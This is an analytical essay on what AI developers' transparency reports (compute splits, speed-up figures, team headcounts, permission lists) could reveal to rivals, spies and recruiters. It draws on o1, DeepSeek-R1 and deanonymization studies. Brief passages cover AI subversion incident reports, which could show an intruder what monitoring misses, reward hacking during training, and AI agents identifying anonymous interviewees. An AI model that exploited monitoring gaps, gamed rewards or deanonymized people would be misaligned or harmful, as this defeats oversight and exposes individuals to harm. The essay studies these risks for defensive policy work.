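These numbers are invented. The calculation assumes that the 40 projects look equally promising to the service before the report, which would not be true if it already had an informant inside the developer. It also assumes that the service makes one attempt on each of four different projects, and that all projects are equally hard to penetrate. Finally, it assumes that the report is accurate, the service believes it, and the developer does not change its security in response.

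Relaxing the assumptions reduces the effect but does not remove it. If there is a 20% chance that the valuable project lies outside the eight, the chance of theft after the report is 12% instead of 15%. A developer could also strengthen its defences around the eight projects, but it would have to cut the success rate of each attempt from 30% to 6% to bring the overall chance back down to 3%. That would be hard, though protecting eight projects is cheaper than protecting 40.

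Naming the project itself would do far more damage. The service would have only one candidate left, so a single attempt would have a 30% chance of success. If it made all four attempts on that project and they were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The true figure is probably lower, because a failed attempt may alert the developer and make the next one harder.

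### What o1 and R1 show about knowing that something works

The calculation covers theft, but a rival may also benefit from learning that an approach works. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something" that is already known to work, according to International Intrigue's *Did China just dethrone OpenAI*. He had an interest in this view, since it makes the companies that catch up with OpenAI look less impressive, but the reasoning is sound. For example, a rival might think an idea has a 20% chance of working at scale, that testing it would cost $10 million and that success would be worth $40 million. The expected payoff is $8 million, which is less than the cost, so the rival does not run the test. If it then hears that another company has succeeded, its estimate might rise only to 60%, because it still has to work out the method. But the expected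 payoff is now $24 million, so the test is worth paying for.

The best-known test of the claim is OpenAI's o1 and the DeepSeek model that followed it. OpenAI published *Learning to reason with LLMs* on 12 September 2024, along with an early version of o1. The company credited o1's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one try at each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI also reported that results kept improving as it used more computing power for reinforcement learning and gave the model more time to think.

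OpenAI named the part of training responsible but did not explain how to reproduce it. In the discussion thread *OpenAI o1*, one reader was "pretty confused about what they did exactly" and asked what reward signal the company had used. OpenAI also showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, listing "competitive advantage" among its reasons. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison found it frustrating that developers paid for the hidden text but could not read it.

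DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. In its own tests R1 beat o1 on five of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues answered the question about the reward. For a first version called R1-Zero they took an existing base model and gave it problems with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and simple rules scored every answer for correctness and for following a required format. The training method then compared each score with the rest of its group:

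advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Leaving the format score aside, if four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with positive advantages and less likely to produce the others. This method raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% without giving it any human examples of reasoning to imitate.

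The paper also describes what to avoid. The team did not use a neural network to score reasoning, because during large-scale training the model tends to learn to earn high scores without doing the task well. For the same reason, the team used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Finding this out independently could have taken a competitor a lot of computing power. The main idea and these warnings fit in two paragraphs, roughly the length of the technique item in the invented report.

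After DeepSeek published the method behind R1, other laboratories tried to replicate it, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In the same article, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that R1 might have inspired, in one way or another, nearly all the work on reinforcement learning in language models up to September 2025. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that others could check and improve the algorithms.

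It is harder to say how much DeepSeek itself owed to OpenAI. It may have developed R1 largely on its own. The technique of comparing answers within a group comes from a 2024 paper whose lead author, Zhihong Shao, was also a core contributor to R1, and four months is a short time to go from nothing to a model that could compete with o1.

*DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reported a claim by David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, that DeepSeek had used distillation to train on OpenAI's model. OpenAI made a similar suggestion, but neither Sacks nor OpenAI disclosed specific evidence of theft, according to *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (AP News, 2025). DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train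 the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's systems, so the base model may have gained some knowledge from them indirectly.

Lewis Tunstall, another of the paper's reviewers, told Scientific American that he could not completely rule out that R1 had trained on OpenAI's examples, but that replication attempts suggested the published recipe was probably good enough without them. This is good evidence that DeepSeek did not need to copy OpenAI, though it does not prove that no copying took place. OpenAI also hid o1's chain of thought, which limited what anyone could copy, since users could collect answers and summaries but not the full reasoning.

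The news about o1 could have helped under either explanation. A team already working on reinforcement learning might have put more chips into it once OpenAI announced that the gains continued with scale. There is no way to separate that effect from the others, because a strong DeepSeek model in January 2025 is consistent with all of them. The history is therefore strong evidence that published methods spread quickly, but only weak evidence about how much it helps to know that a method exists.

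The weak evidence matters less than it might for a speed-up figure. Knowing that something works is valuable to a rival who doubts it, but by late 2026 few serious competitors can doubt that AI speeds up AI research, since Anthropic, OpenAI and METR have all published evidence that it does. One more developer reporting a speed-up of 1.5 would not change anyone's investment, but news that AI can choose experiments as well as experienced researchers might, because most developers still leave that choice to people.

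### Permission lists and incident reports

Some disclosures contain no research secrets but make them easier to reach. One example is a list of which actions AI systems may take and which need human approval. Research agents often have access to code, data and computing clusters, much as employees do, and an intruder who took control of an agent could use that access. A detailed list would show which agents are most worth controlling and which of their actions no person would check. Chan and colleagues think a general statement, such as that AI cannot change production code on its own, is probably less sensitive.

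They also caution that formal permissions may not match practice, because staff may readily grant exceptions or approve requests without much thought. Some information about actual practice is already public. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". An intruder could guess from such remarks that people miss things in AI-written code, and a permission list would also reveal the specific places where nobody is looking.

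Incident reports pose a similar problem. For each subversion incident, Chan and colleagues want companies to record what the AI system attempted, in which task, how severe it was and how the company detected it. Other developers and governments could learn a lot from these records, but an intruder could also use them to learn what the company monitors and, by elimination, what it probably does not. Reporting only the number and severity of incidents would reveal much less. A full description becomes safer to share once the company has fixed the weakness and looked for others like it, though other companies may still have the same weakness.

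In the theft calculation, this kind of information raises the success rate of each attempt. If it doubled the rate from 30% to 60%, the chance of theft would rise from 3% to 6%, even if the list of 40 projects were not narrowed. If another report also narrowed the list to eight, the chance would reach 30%. A reviewer who judged the two disclosures separately would see increases of 3 and 12 percentage points, but together they add 27.

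### What the invented developer should publish

The developer can state in the public report that AI leads 30% of research tasks, because this figure describes the company as a whole and resembles one that Anthropic already publishes. The developer should define "leads", since the number means little without a definition. It should not break the figure down by team or narrow research area, because that would show where AI has taken over most of the work.

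The developer can also publish the speed-up figure of 1.5. It can explain how it made the estimate, for example by polling staff or comparing similar projects from different years, because this describes the measurement rather than the research, but it should not say what caused the speed-up. Before each new report, someone who knows the projects should compare the figure with the previous one. If it has jumped, they should consider what an outsider could work out from the date of the jump.

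The developer should leave out the paragraph on the technique, including the technique's name. If it cut the explanation but kept the name, an intelligence service would still know which project to attack. Replacing the name with "reinforcement learning" would narrow the search to eight projects. If readers need some account of the cause, the developer could write that most of the gain came from better use of AI and not from more chips. METR has already published a similar finding about Anthropic, and the statement would rule out almost none of the 40 projects. There is less reason to withhold the technique if it is already in published papers, since the paragraph would then reveal only that this developer uses it and finds it worthwhile. That could still help a rival choose among a dozen published ideas, so the developer should check how many other developers are known to use the technique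 before naming it.

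## What compute figures reveal about research strategy

A developer that leaves a technique out of its report may still hint at it by disclosing how much computing power goes to each kind of research. Chips are scarce and expensive, so a company that moves billions of dollars' worth of computing power from one kind of research to another probably has a good reason. Outsiders can already estimate how much computing power the largest developers have, but they know much less about how each developer divides it, which such a report would show.

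### The categories and why overseers want them

Chan and colleagues propose breaking down a company's computing power by seven uses, and they rate this information as highly sensitive. The first three uses, pre-training, mid-training and post-training, are successive stages of making a model. Mid-training usually means further training on smaller and more carefully chosen data, and post-training includes reinforcement learning. The other four are evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. Internal inference means running models as the company's own coding and research agents, and external deployment means running them for customers.

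Regulators and auditors who follow automated research care most about internal inference. If AI systems take over research work, the computing power they run on should grow. But a growing company uses more computing power for everything, so Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal inference with external deployment. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on internal agents and $20 billion on serving customers. If both amounts double the next year, the company has grown, but its research may be no more automated than before. If only the internal spending doubles, agents are probably doing more of the research. The invented report leaves out spending on serving customers, so its readers could not make this comparison.

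Even a full breakdown of compute can mislead overseers. If agents come to need half as much compute per task, a constant 15% share supports twice as much work. The categories also overlap. When an agent launches an experiment, one company might count the chips under experiments and another under agents. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because the model has to produce many attempts to learn from.

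Chan and colleagues also propose a simpler measure, the capital share, which is the cost of computing power divided by all research spending, including wages. A developer that spends $20 billion on research compute and $5 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%. A rise may mean AI is replacing human labour, but the share also rises when chips become more expensive or a training run gets larger. Rivals and overseers would both learn less from the capital share than from a full split.

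### What a rival can and cannot infer

Suppose the invented developer had published the same compute line six months earlier, and analysts put its research compute at $20 billion a year. That total is realistic for a leading company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and that in 2025 it split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving its products. The amounts below are invented and are given as annual rates, meaning what the developer would spend in a year at that quarter's pace.

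| Use of research compute | Share six months ago | Share now | Annual rate then | Annual rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 45% | 25% | $9 billion | $5 billion |
| Reinforcement learning | 15% | 35% | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| Experiments | 25% | 25% | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Internal agents | 15% | 15% | $3 billion | $3 billion |

A rival would notice that spending on reinforcement learning had risen from $3 billion to $7 billion, and would naturally infer that the developer now expects more progress from an extra dollar of reinforcement learning than from an extra dollar of pre-training. Budgets are more believable than statements on this point, because moving $4 billion to one line of research means giving up something else. A rival unsure how to divide its own chips would get a strong hint from a company that had already paid for the experiments.

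The budget shift would also give a foreign intelligence service a hint about which projects to target. In the earlier theft calculation, eight of the developer's 40 projects were in reinforcement learning, and the service had a 3% chance of stealing the one valuable secret if it picked four projects at random. Suppose the shift persuades the service to focus on reinforcement learning, and there is a 60% chance that the secret is there. Targeting four of those eight projects would then succeed 9% of the time (60% × 50% × 30%), triple the earlier risk, even though the developer hadn't described any research.

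Unlike DeepSeek's paper on R1, the table would not reveal how the developer gets its results. The shift may not even reflect a change of strategy. Developers normally pre-train a large model and then apply reinforcement learning to it, so the same chips might have moved to the next stage on schedule. The following two or three reports would show whether they moved back. Meanwhile, a rival that thought a large model had entered its last stage of training could guess that a release was a few months away and plan its own launch around it.

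Growth in the total could change the interpretation even more. The table assumes $20 billion a year at both dates, but Epoch AI's figures show OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in electrical power, tripling each year. If the invented developer were growing that fast, its research compute six months ago would have run at about $11.5 billion a year. Pre-training would have barely changed, going from $5.2 billion to $5 billion, while reinforcement learning would have grown from $1.7 billion to $7 billion. This would mean the developer still thinks pre-training is worth $5 billion a year and has put most of its new chips into reinforcement learning, whereas a constant total would mean it has cut pre-training spending by almost half. A rival would want to know which is true, and would need accurate totals for both dates as well as the shares to find out. A developer that publishes the detailed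 split therefore has a reason not to confirm the total.

A company may also move chips for reasons unrelated to research, as OpenAI did when it restricted its Astra model in August. Readers can calculate Astra's share of compute, which OpenAI did not state in its text, from the percentages it published about that week. If Astra started with 1 unit of compute and lost 59.2% of it, the other models gained about 85% of that loss, or 0.85 × 0.592 = 0.503 units. Since this was a 17.2% increase for them, they must have started with about 2.9 units. Astra's share of the reinforcement learning compute that OpenAI analysed therefore fell from about 25% to about 11% in a week.

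The share fell because OpenAI tightened security, but someone who saw only those two figures might conclude that it had lost faith in Astra. The starting share of 25% also does not show how much ordinary research OpenAI was doing on the model, because from 20 July to 6 August it used most of the chips allotted to Astra-class experiments to test safety and security improvements.

### Merging pre-training and reinforcement learning

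The invented developer can hide the shift by combining pre-training and reinforcement learning into a single line called "training". That line would be 60% both six months ago (45% + 15%) and now (25% + 35%), with experiments still at 25% and internal agents at 15%. Rivals would see no change, and overseers would still have the agents' share, which is the most useful figure for judging automation.

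The merged training share stays at 60% only because reinforcement learning's 20-point gain came entirely from pre-training. If ten of those points had come from experiments instead, the merged share would have risen to 70%. A rival would then know that the developer was devoting a larger share of its compute to training, but not which kind of training had grown.

The developer should merge the lines from its first report onwards. If it published all four and then merged two in the quarter when the shift happened, readers would reasonably suspect a change in one of them. Merging also fails if a rival can find one of the merged figures elsewhere and subtract it from the total. Chan and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute for the models it covers, and anyone who learned the pre-training figure could work out the rest.

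Anthropic has merged its categories much further. It published the prospectus for its planned share listing in October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, and estimates that training, research and internal use together took at least $5.93 billion. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. Merging the categories protects its research strategy, but it also prevents an overseer from seeing how much of the $5.93 billion went to internal agents.

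Executives sometimes disclose an even vaguer split of compute. In February 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected a claim that the company had become a hard place to do original research. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) quotes him as saying that long-term, foundational research accounts for "the majority of our compute and investment". Without a definition of foundational research, rivals and regulators can learn almost nothing from the statement.

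A reasonable compromise for the hypothetical developer is to report its compute in three categories: 60% for training, 25% for experiments and 15% for internal agents. It could also report the ratio of internal agent use to customer use, which would let overseers make the comparison that Chan and colleagues recommend. Combining its figures with those of other developers would hide more, but has other problems.

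### What outsiders already estimate

AI developers used to publish how much computing power went into each model. Chan and colleagues write that many frontier companies, which they don't name, stopped disclosing it for pre-training in 2024. OpenAI had stopped by March 2023, when it withheld GPT-4's training compute from the model's technical report, citing competition and safety. Since then outsiders have estimated training compute from press leaks, satellite images, electricity figures and company accounts.

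In 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI had spent its compute budget in 2024. He started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024. The figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion as one year's share of research compute costs spread over "multiple years". He assumed this meant two years, so he doubled the $1 billion and added the training figure to get about $5 billion for research and development. Assuming three years would have given $6 billion. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. He checked the total against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and reports that it was losing a lot of money, and found them consistent.

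He then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. For GPT-4.5, he used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and a third-party estimate to put the number of Nvidia H100 chips at 40,000 to 100,000. He estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and that each chip cost $1.50 to $3 per hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the ninefold range shows how hard it is to isolate one model's training from outside. A rival who tried to subtract pre-training from the invented developer's merged line would have the same difficulty.

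You's best estimate for all the released models was about $500 million, or a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the analysis for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute when they listed in Hong Kong. Final runs used 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works could therefore reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. This is a good reason to protect experimental results, although a competitor would still need to run some experiments to make a borrowed idea work.

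If copying saves experiments, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. When Denain and Wu left out the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share fell to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. Nobody could use such ratios to show that one company had copied another, or use the 25% that the invented developer spends on experiments to judge how original its research is.

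Estimates of total capacity are better, especially for OpenAI, the only frontier developer to have disclosed its electrical power capacity over time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert those figures into chips. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Epoch assumed that the company's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold a few months earlier, divided the power among the types of chip, and converted the result to H100 equivalents. This gave 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million. For the end of 2024 the two methods were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

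The same percentage error would put the invented developer's research compute between $14 billion and $25 billion a year, and its current spending on reinforcement learning between $5 billion and $9 billion. The error would not affect the shares, so a rival could still see that reinforcement learning's share had more than doubled.

Anthropic had not disclosed its capacity in gigawatts, so Epoch relied mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch widened its error range because OpenAI had an interest in how its competitor looked. The memo put Anthropic at about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, whereas reported cloud spending suggested only 42%. Epoch offers several possible explanations for the gap, including cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year. It also checked the estimate against Project Rainier, a group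 of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, where the Indiana site alone had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. These checks support a total of around 1.2 million H100s for Anthropic, with a range of roughly 0.8 to 1.7 million. The memo also shows that rivals estimate each other's resources without waiting for official reports.

Anthropic's prospectus can be used to partly check the leaks behind such estimates. Based on press reports in December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the company's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its compute spending at $6.8 billion, including $4.1 billion for research. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, the actual revenue was $4.6 billion. The prospectus puts compute spending in the first half of 2025 at $2.33 billion. If the leaked total is right, Anthropic spent about $4.5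 billion in the second half, which is plausible because its compute bill nearly quadrupled in the following year.

None of these methods reveals how a developer divides its research compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Analysts can sometimes work out part of the split, but only after a release and only for models the public can use. In September 2025, for example, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had usually used about 100 times more for each generation. The invented developer would give away little by confirming a total that analysts already know to within about 30%, provided that it reported its training lines as one figure. Publishing the four-way split would give analysts information they could not get from satellite images or financial accounts.

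### Turning spending per researcher into a total

Companies also release figures about individual staff that outsiders can scale up. OpenAI published no average or total for its researchers' use of agents, but it reported daily figures of more than $600 at the median and more than $7,000 at the 90th percentile, from which outsiders can calculate a minimum average.

Half of the researchers are at or below the median, and the calculation counts them as using nothing. The next 40% each use at least $600, and the top 10% at least $7,000:

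average ≥ (0.5 × $0) + (0.4 × $600) + (0.1 × $7,000) = $940 a day

Calculating a total also requires a headcount, which OpenAI did not give. Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart last updated in July 2026, puts the whole company at roughly 4,500 employees. If we assume that 1,000 of them belong to the research organisation, they use at least $940,000 a day, or $235 million over 250 working days. If we assume 2,000, the minimum doubles.

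The real figure is probably much higher. Many people in the lower half must use agents, those between the median and the 90th percentile may use several thousand dollars' worth, and nothing limits the heaviest users. OpenAI also says that its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents, and that total use is rising quickly.

However, the agents cost OpenAI less than $235 million to run. Fortune (2026) described the $600 a day as "computing costs", but OpenAI calculated it from the prices it charges outside developers, which include a profit margin. A margin of about 50% on OpenAI's inference has been called plausible for 2024 (You). Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026. At those margins, $235 million of use would cost between about $35 million and $118 million to provide. Neither margin is OpenAI's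 current one, so this range only illustrates how large the gap between price and cost can be. If a company has too few chips to serve all its customers, the list price is closer to the revenue it gives up when its own staff use the chips.

A rival could compare the $235 million estimate with OpenAI's $50 billion budget for 2026. If half of that budget goes to research, the estimate is less than 1% of research spending, and even three times as much would be less than 3%. This suggests that running coding agents takes a small part of OpenAI's research compute and that training and experiments take most of the rest, though the headcount is a guess and the experiments that agents launch would count separately. The invented developer's 15% for internal agents would look very high by comparison, and a rival might want to know what those agents were doing.

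Each extra statistic makes such calculations more precise. From the median alone, an outsider could have shown only that the average was at least $300 a day. Adding the 90th percentile more than tripled that minimum. A developer that wants to show how quickly its use of agents is growing could publish an index instead of dollar amounts, for example by setting the first quarter at 100 and reporting 180 for the second. OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's daily use during 2026, which Willison (2026) called the best illustration of the year's change, shows such a trend in dollars. With only an index, overseers could still follow the growth at each company, but they could not compare how much different companies use agents.

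## What names, teams and headcounts reveal

An outsider who knows the total headcount can turn spending per researcher into a company-wide figure. A single team's headcount can help identify its members, even if the report names nobody. The line in the invented quarterly report about a team of 12 that automates the choice of experiments reveals the group's employer, subject and size, and an outsider can often find the names in public professional profiles.

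### How an outsider could find the team of 12

Suppose the invented developer has 2,000 research staff, and an outsider wants to contact someone on the team. A search of public profiles turns up 60 employees who mention automated experiments or closely related work, and eight of them are on the team. The outsider then looks for other signs that someone is on the team. Some of the 60 wrote papers on choosing experiments before they joined the developer. One gave a conference talk and thanked several colleagues by name. Two specialists in the subject joined in the same month. Fifteen people show at least two such signs, and seven of those are on the team.

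The table shows how many team members the outsider could expect to reach by approaching ten people picked at random from each list. All the numbers are invented.

| List the outsider picks from | People on the list | Team members on the list | Team members reached in ten approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research staff | 2,000 | 12 | 0.06 |
| Everyone in "research tooling" | 200 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Profiles that mention the subject | 60 | 8 | 1.3 |
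| People with two or more signs | 15 | 7 | 4.7 |

An outsider who picks from the shortest list is almost 80 times as likely to choose a team member as one who picks from all research staff. The papers, talks and profiles were already public, but the report gives the outsider a reason to search them for this subject rather than for one of the developer's other 39 projects. Knowing the team's size also helps the outsider decide when to stop searching, since a list of 15 candidates for a team of 12 probably includes most of the team.

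Repeated headcounts can also reveal who has left. If the team shrinks from 12 to 11 in the quarter when one of the 15 announces a new job, that person was probably a member. Former members may be easier to approach, because the developer no longer sees who contacts them.

If the report said "research tooling, about 200 staff" instead, it would hide both the team's subject and its small size. An outsider who listed all 200 people and approached ten at random would reach an average of 0.6 team members, and the rounded number would hide single departures. The wider category would not stop someone who already suspected that the developer was automating its choice of experiments, because the same search would produce the same 15 names. It would also make the team's growth harder for overseers to notice. If the team grew from 12 to 40, the category would grow from 200 to 228, which looks like ordinary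 hiring. As with merged compute lines, the category would no longer hide the team's size if the developer stated elsewhere that 188 of the 200 build internal software.

### Project descriptions can identify people

Research on anonymous interviews suggests that a description of someone's work can identify them even without their name. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) gave the interviews with scientists to AI agents that could search the web. Li matched six of the 24 interviews that mentioned published research to specific publications. Some were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tried a similar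 attack on 33 of the scientists and identified nine.

Both studies had to judge the matches by hand, because the dataset contains no names to check against. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, solved this by generating 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people. The best AI models identified about 48% of them. That rate overstates the risk for ordinary employees, because the people behind the interviews had all posted about themselves on Reddit with links to their own pages. Wen and Li verified only 43 matches (3.4%) among Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews. They also tested a common precaution by masking the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the artificial interviews that the models had identified. More worryingly, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample.

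An interview contains far more detail than one line in a quarterly report, so none of these rates applies directly to the team of 12. But the interviews were anonymous, whereas the report comes from a known employer, which narrows the search to a few thousand people. Li also warns that a project nobody can identify today may become identifiable when a paper about it appears.

A developer can run the same attack on its own draft by giving the team line to several AI agents and asking who is probably on the team. The developer should check what the agents found as well as what they answered. When Wen and Li instructed models to protect privacy, the model had already found the name in 37% of the responses that withheld it.

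Quotations from staff need the same check. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. Open-ended answers to the staff surveys that Chan and colleagues propose carry the same risk, and a manager could identify who wrote them more easily than a spy could.

### Hiring by rivals

The best-documented use of knowledge about individual researchers is lawful recruitment. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, recruited for a new AI laboratory from a list of top researchers. *Mark Zuckerberg’s Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach*, a Wall Street Journal article reposted by iTiger, describes how he read research papers to find candidates. He and two other executives discussed hundreds of people in a group chat, including whether each preferred email, text or WhatsApp. He looked especially for the most-cited authors and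 offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million, according to eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*.

Four OpenAI researchers joined Meta in late June, as Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*. Days later, Zuckerberg named 11 recruits from OpenAI and other companies in an internal memo that CNBC obtained, according to Paoli (2025). The leaked memo gave any company that wanted to hire them back a list of names.

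Meta apparently found these people through their publications and reputations, without needing a report on headcount. This works less well for researchers whose best work is secret. If a report mentioned a small team working on a valuable problem, that could lead a recruiter to look again at people with few recent citations. Hiring them would be lawful, but disputes can follow if they also take files, as xAI alleges Xuechen Li did in its suit against him.

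### Secret approaches by states

Most official warnings about covert recruitment concern people outside the AI industry. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, described the usual method in a bulletin, IC3's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*. Chinese military intelligence officers pose as consultants or recruiters and advertise for analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. They rank the CVs by each applicant's likely access to sensitive information. Applicants who pass a virtual interview write a harmless trial report, and the officers then ask for more privileged information. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report. The bulletin is about government and military personnel and the academics, journalists and others around them.

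That month the US Justice Department announced the seizure of 13 web domains belonging to sham consulting firms. According to the affidavit, the people behind the firms used AI-generated photographs and stolen identities to target current and former holders of security clearances. These are allegations, and the alleged conspirators deny that any foreign government was involved. In 2025 the department had charged two people with acting for Chinese intelligence, partly by helping to recruit members of the US military. MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, gave members of Parliament a similar warning in November 2025, according to Hui (2025).

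The method would work just as well on an AI researcher, for whom paid consulting is a normal offer. According to the law firm Steptoe, Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI has said that such recruiters begin with innocuous tasks and may later ask for proprietary company information. States can also recruit openly. ASIS International recounts how the United Arab Emirates tried to hire staff of the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service at a meeting attended by the head of an Emirati AI company. Those staff were government technologists, and there is little evidence of similar attempts to recruit employees of AI developers beyond the contested case of an OpenAI engineer charged over a recording device. Prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit the engineer.

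There is better evidence that hackers have singled out AI staff. The security company Proofpoint's *Security Brief* reports that in May 2024 an unidentified group sent malware to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. The sender pretended to have problems with an AI tool and wanted to reach "technical personnel". Proofpoint thought the aim was probably to obtain non-public information about generative AI, but could not confidently link the campaign to a state. Such narrow targeting is rare, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024).

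OpenAI later said that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, had posed as a ChatGPT user to send malware to OpenAI's staff, and that the attempt had failed (Fortune, 2024). Proofpoint uses nearly the same name for its group, so the organisation it left unnamed was probably OpenAI. Almost all the email addresses targeted in the group's campaigns seemed to be publicly available. The hackers still had to choose whom to email, and a published team list would have made that easier.

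### Pressure through family, travel and the law

A government can pressure a researcher who has relatives or property in its territory or who needs its passport. In April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies about this danger. Their letter, which Banks's office published in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), cites a 2025 report that China intimidates Chinese citizens and ethnic Chinese people abroad who work on frontier AI. The senators add that those with family or financial ties to the mainland are especially exposed. The letter describes no individual case of such pressure at an AI company. Its main example is Linwei Ding, whom a judge has since acquitted of espionage.

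China's reported travel limits on AI staff are meant to keep Chinese secrets in. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, its employees began surrendering their passports, apparently in March 2025, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang also warned leading AI researchers and executives against visiting the United States, though there was no formal ban at the time. The officials feared that travellers might reveal technical information or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips.

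China's travel limits on AI workers widened in 2026. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) relays reports of restrictions at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms* summarises Bloomberg's reporting that some senior AI workers now need approval to travel abroad, and that officials choose them by strategic value instead of seniority or employer. From 1 July, new rules on outbound investment also restricted sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *China Imposes Exit Restrictions to Prevent AI and High-Tech Talent Outflow* (2026) describes still newer rules that let authorities ban citizens from leaving, but it gives their start date as September 2024, which is probably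 wrong.

These controls are only indirect evidence about the coercion of researchers at American companies. They suggest that a government is willing to draw up lists of individual researchers and has legal power over some of them. Such a government would find a published name far more useful than a headcount, because it could check the person's relatives, property and travel. A breakdown by nationality could be nearly as useful. The senators asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employs and how many have privileged access to model weights. If a company published that 2 of its 12 specialists were Chinese nationals, those two would be about as easy to identify as if it had named them.

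### Whether automation makes each person a better target

If AI systems take over most research tasks, fewer people may understand and direct the work. Chan and colleagues treat a falling headcount as a possible sign of automation. They also expect researchers' performance to vary more if some people use AI much better than others. An employee who directs dozens of agents sees results that were once spread across a whole team, so a spy who recruited that employee would learn more. If the invented team shrank from 12 to four while its output grew, an outsider could infer that the automation worked and which people still mattered.

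However, Chan and colleagues point out that headcount could stay high or even rise while people are still needed for tasks such as setting research direction, and that it can change for reasons other than automation, such as funding or a change of strategy. Automation may also make people less important to a thief, who could copy the agents' logs instead of recruiting the person in charge.

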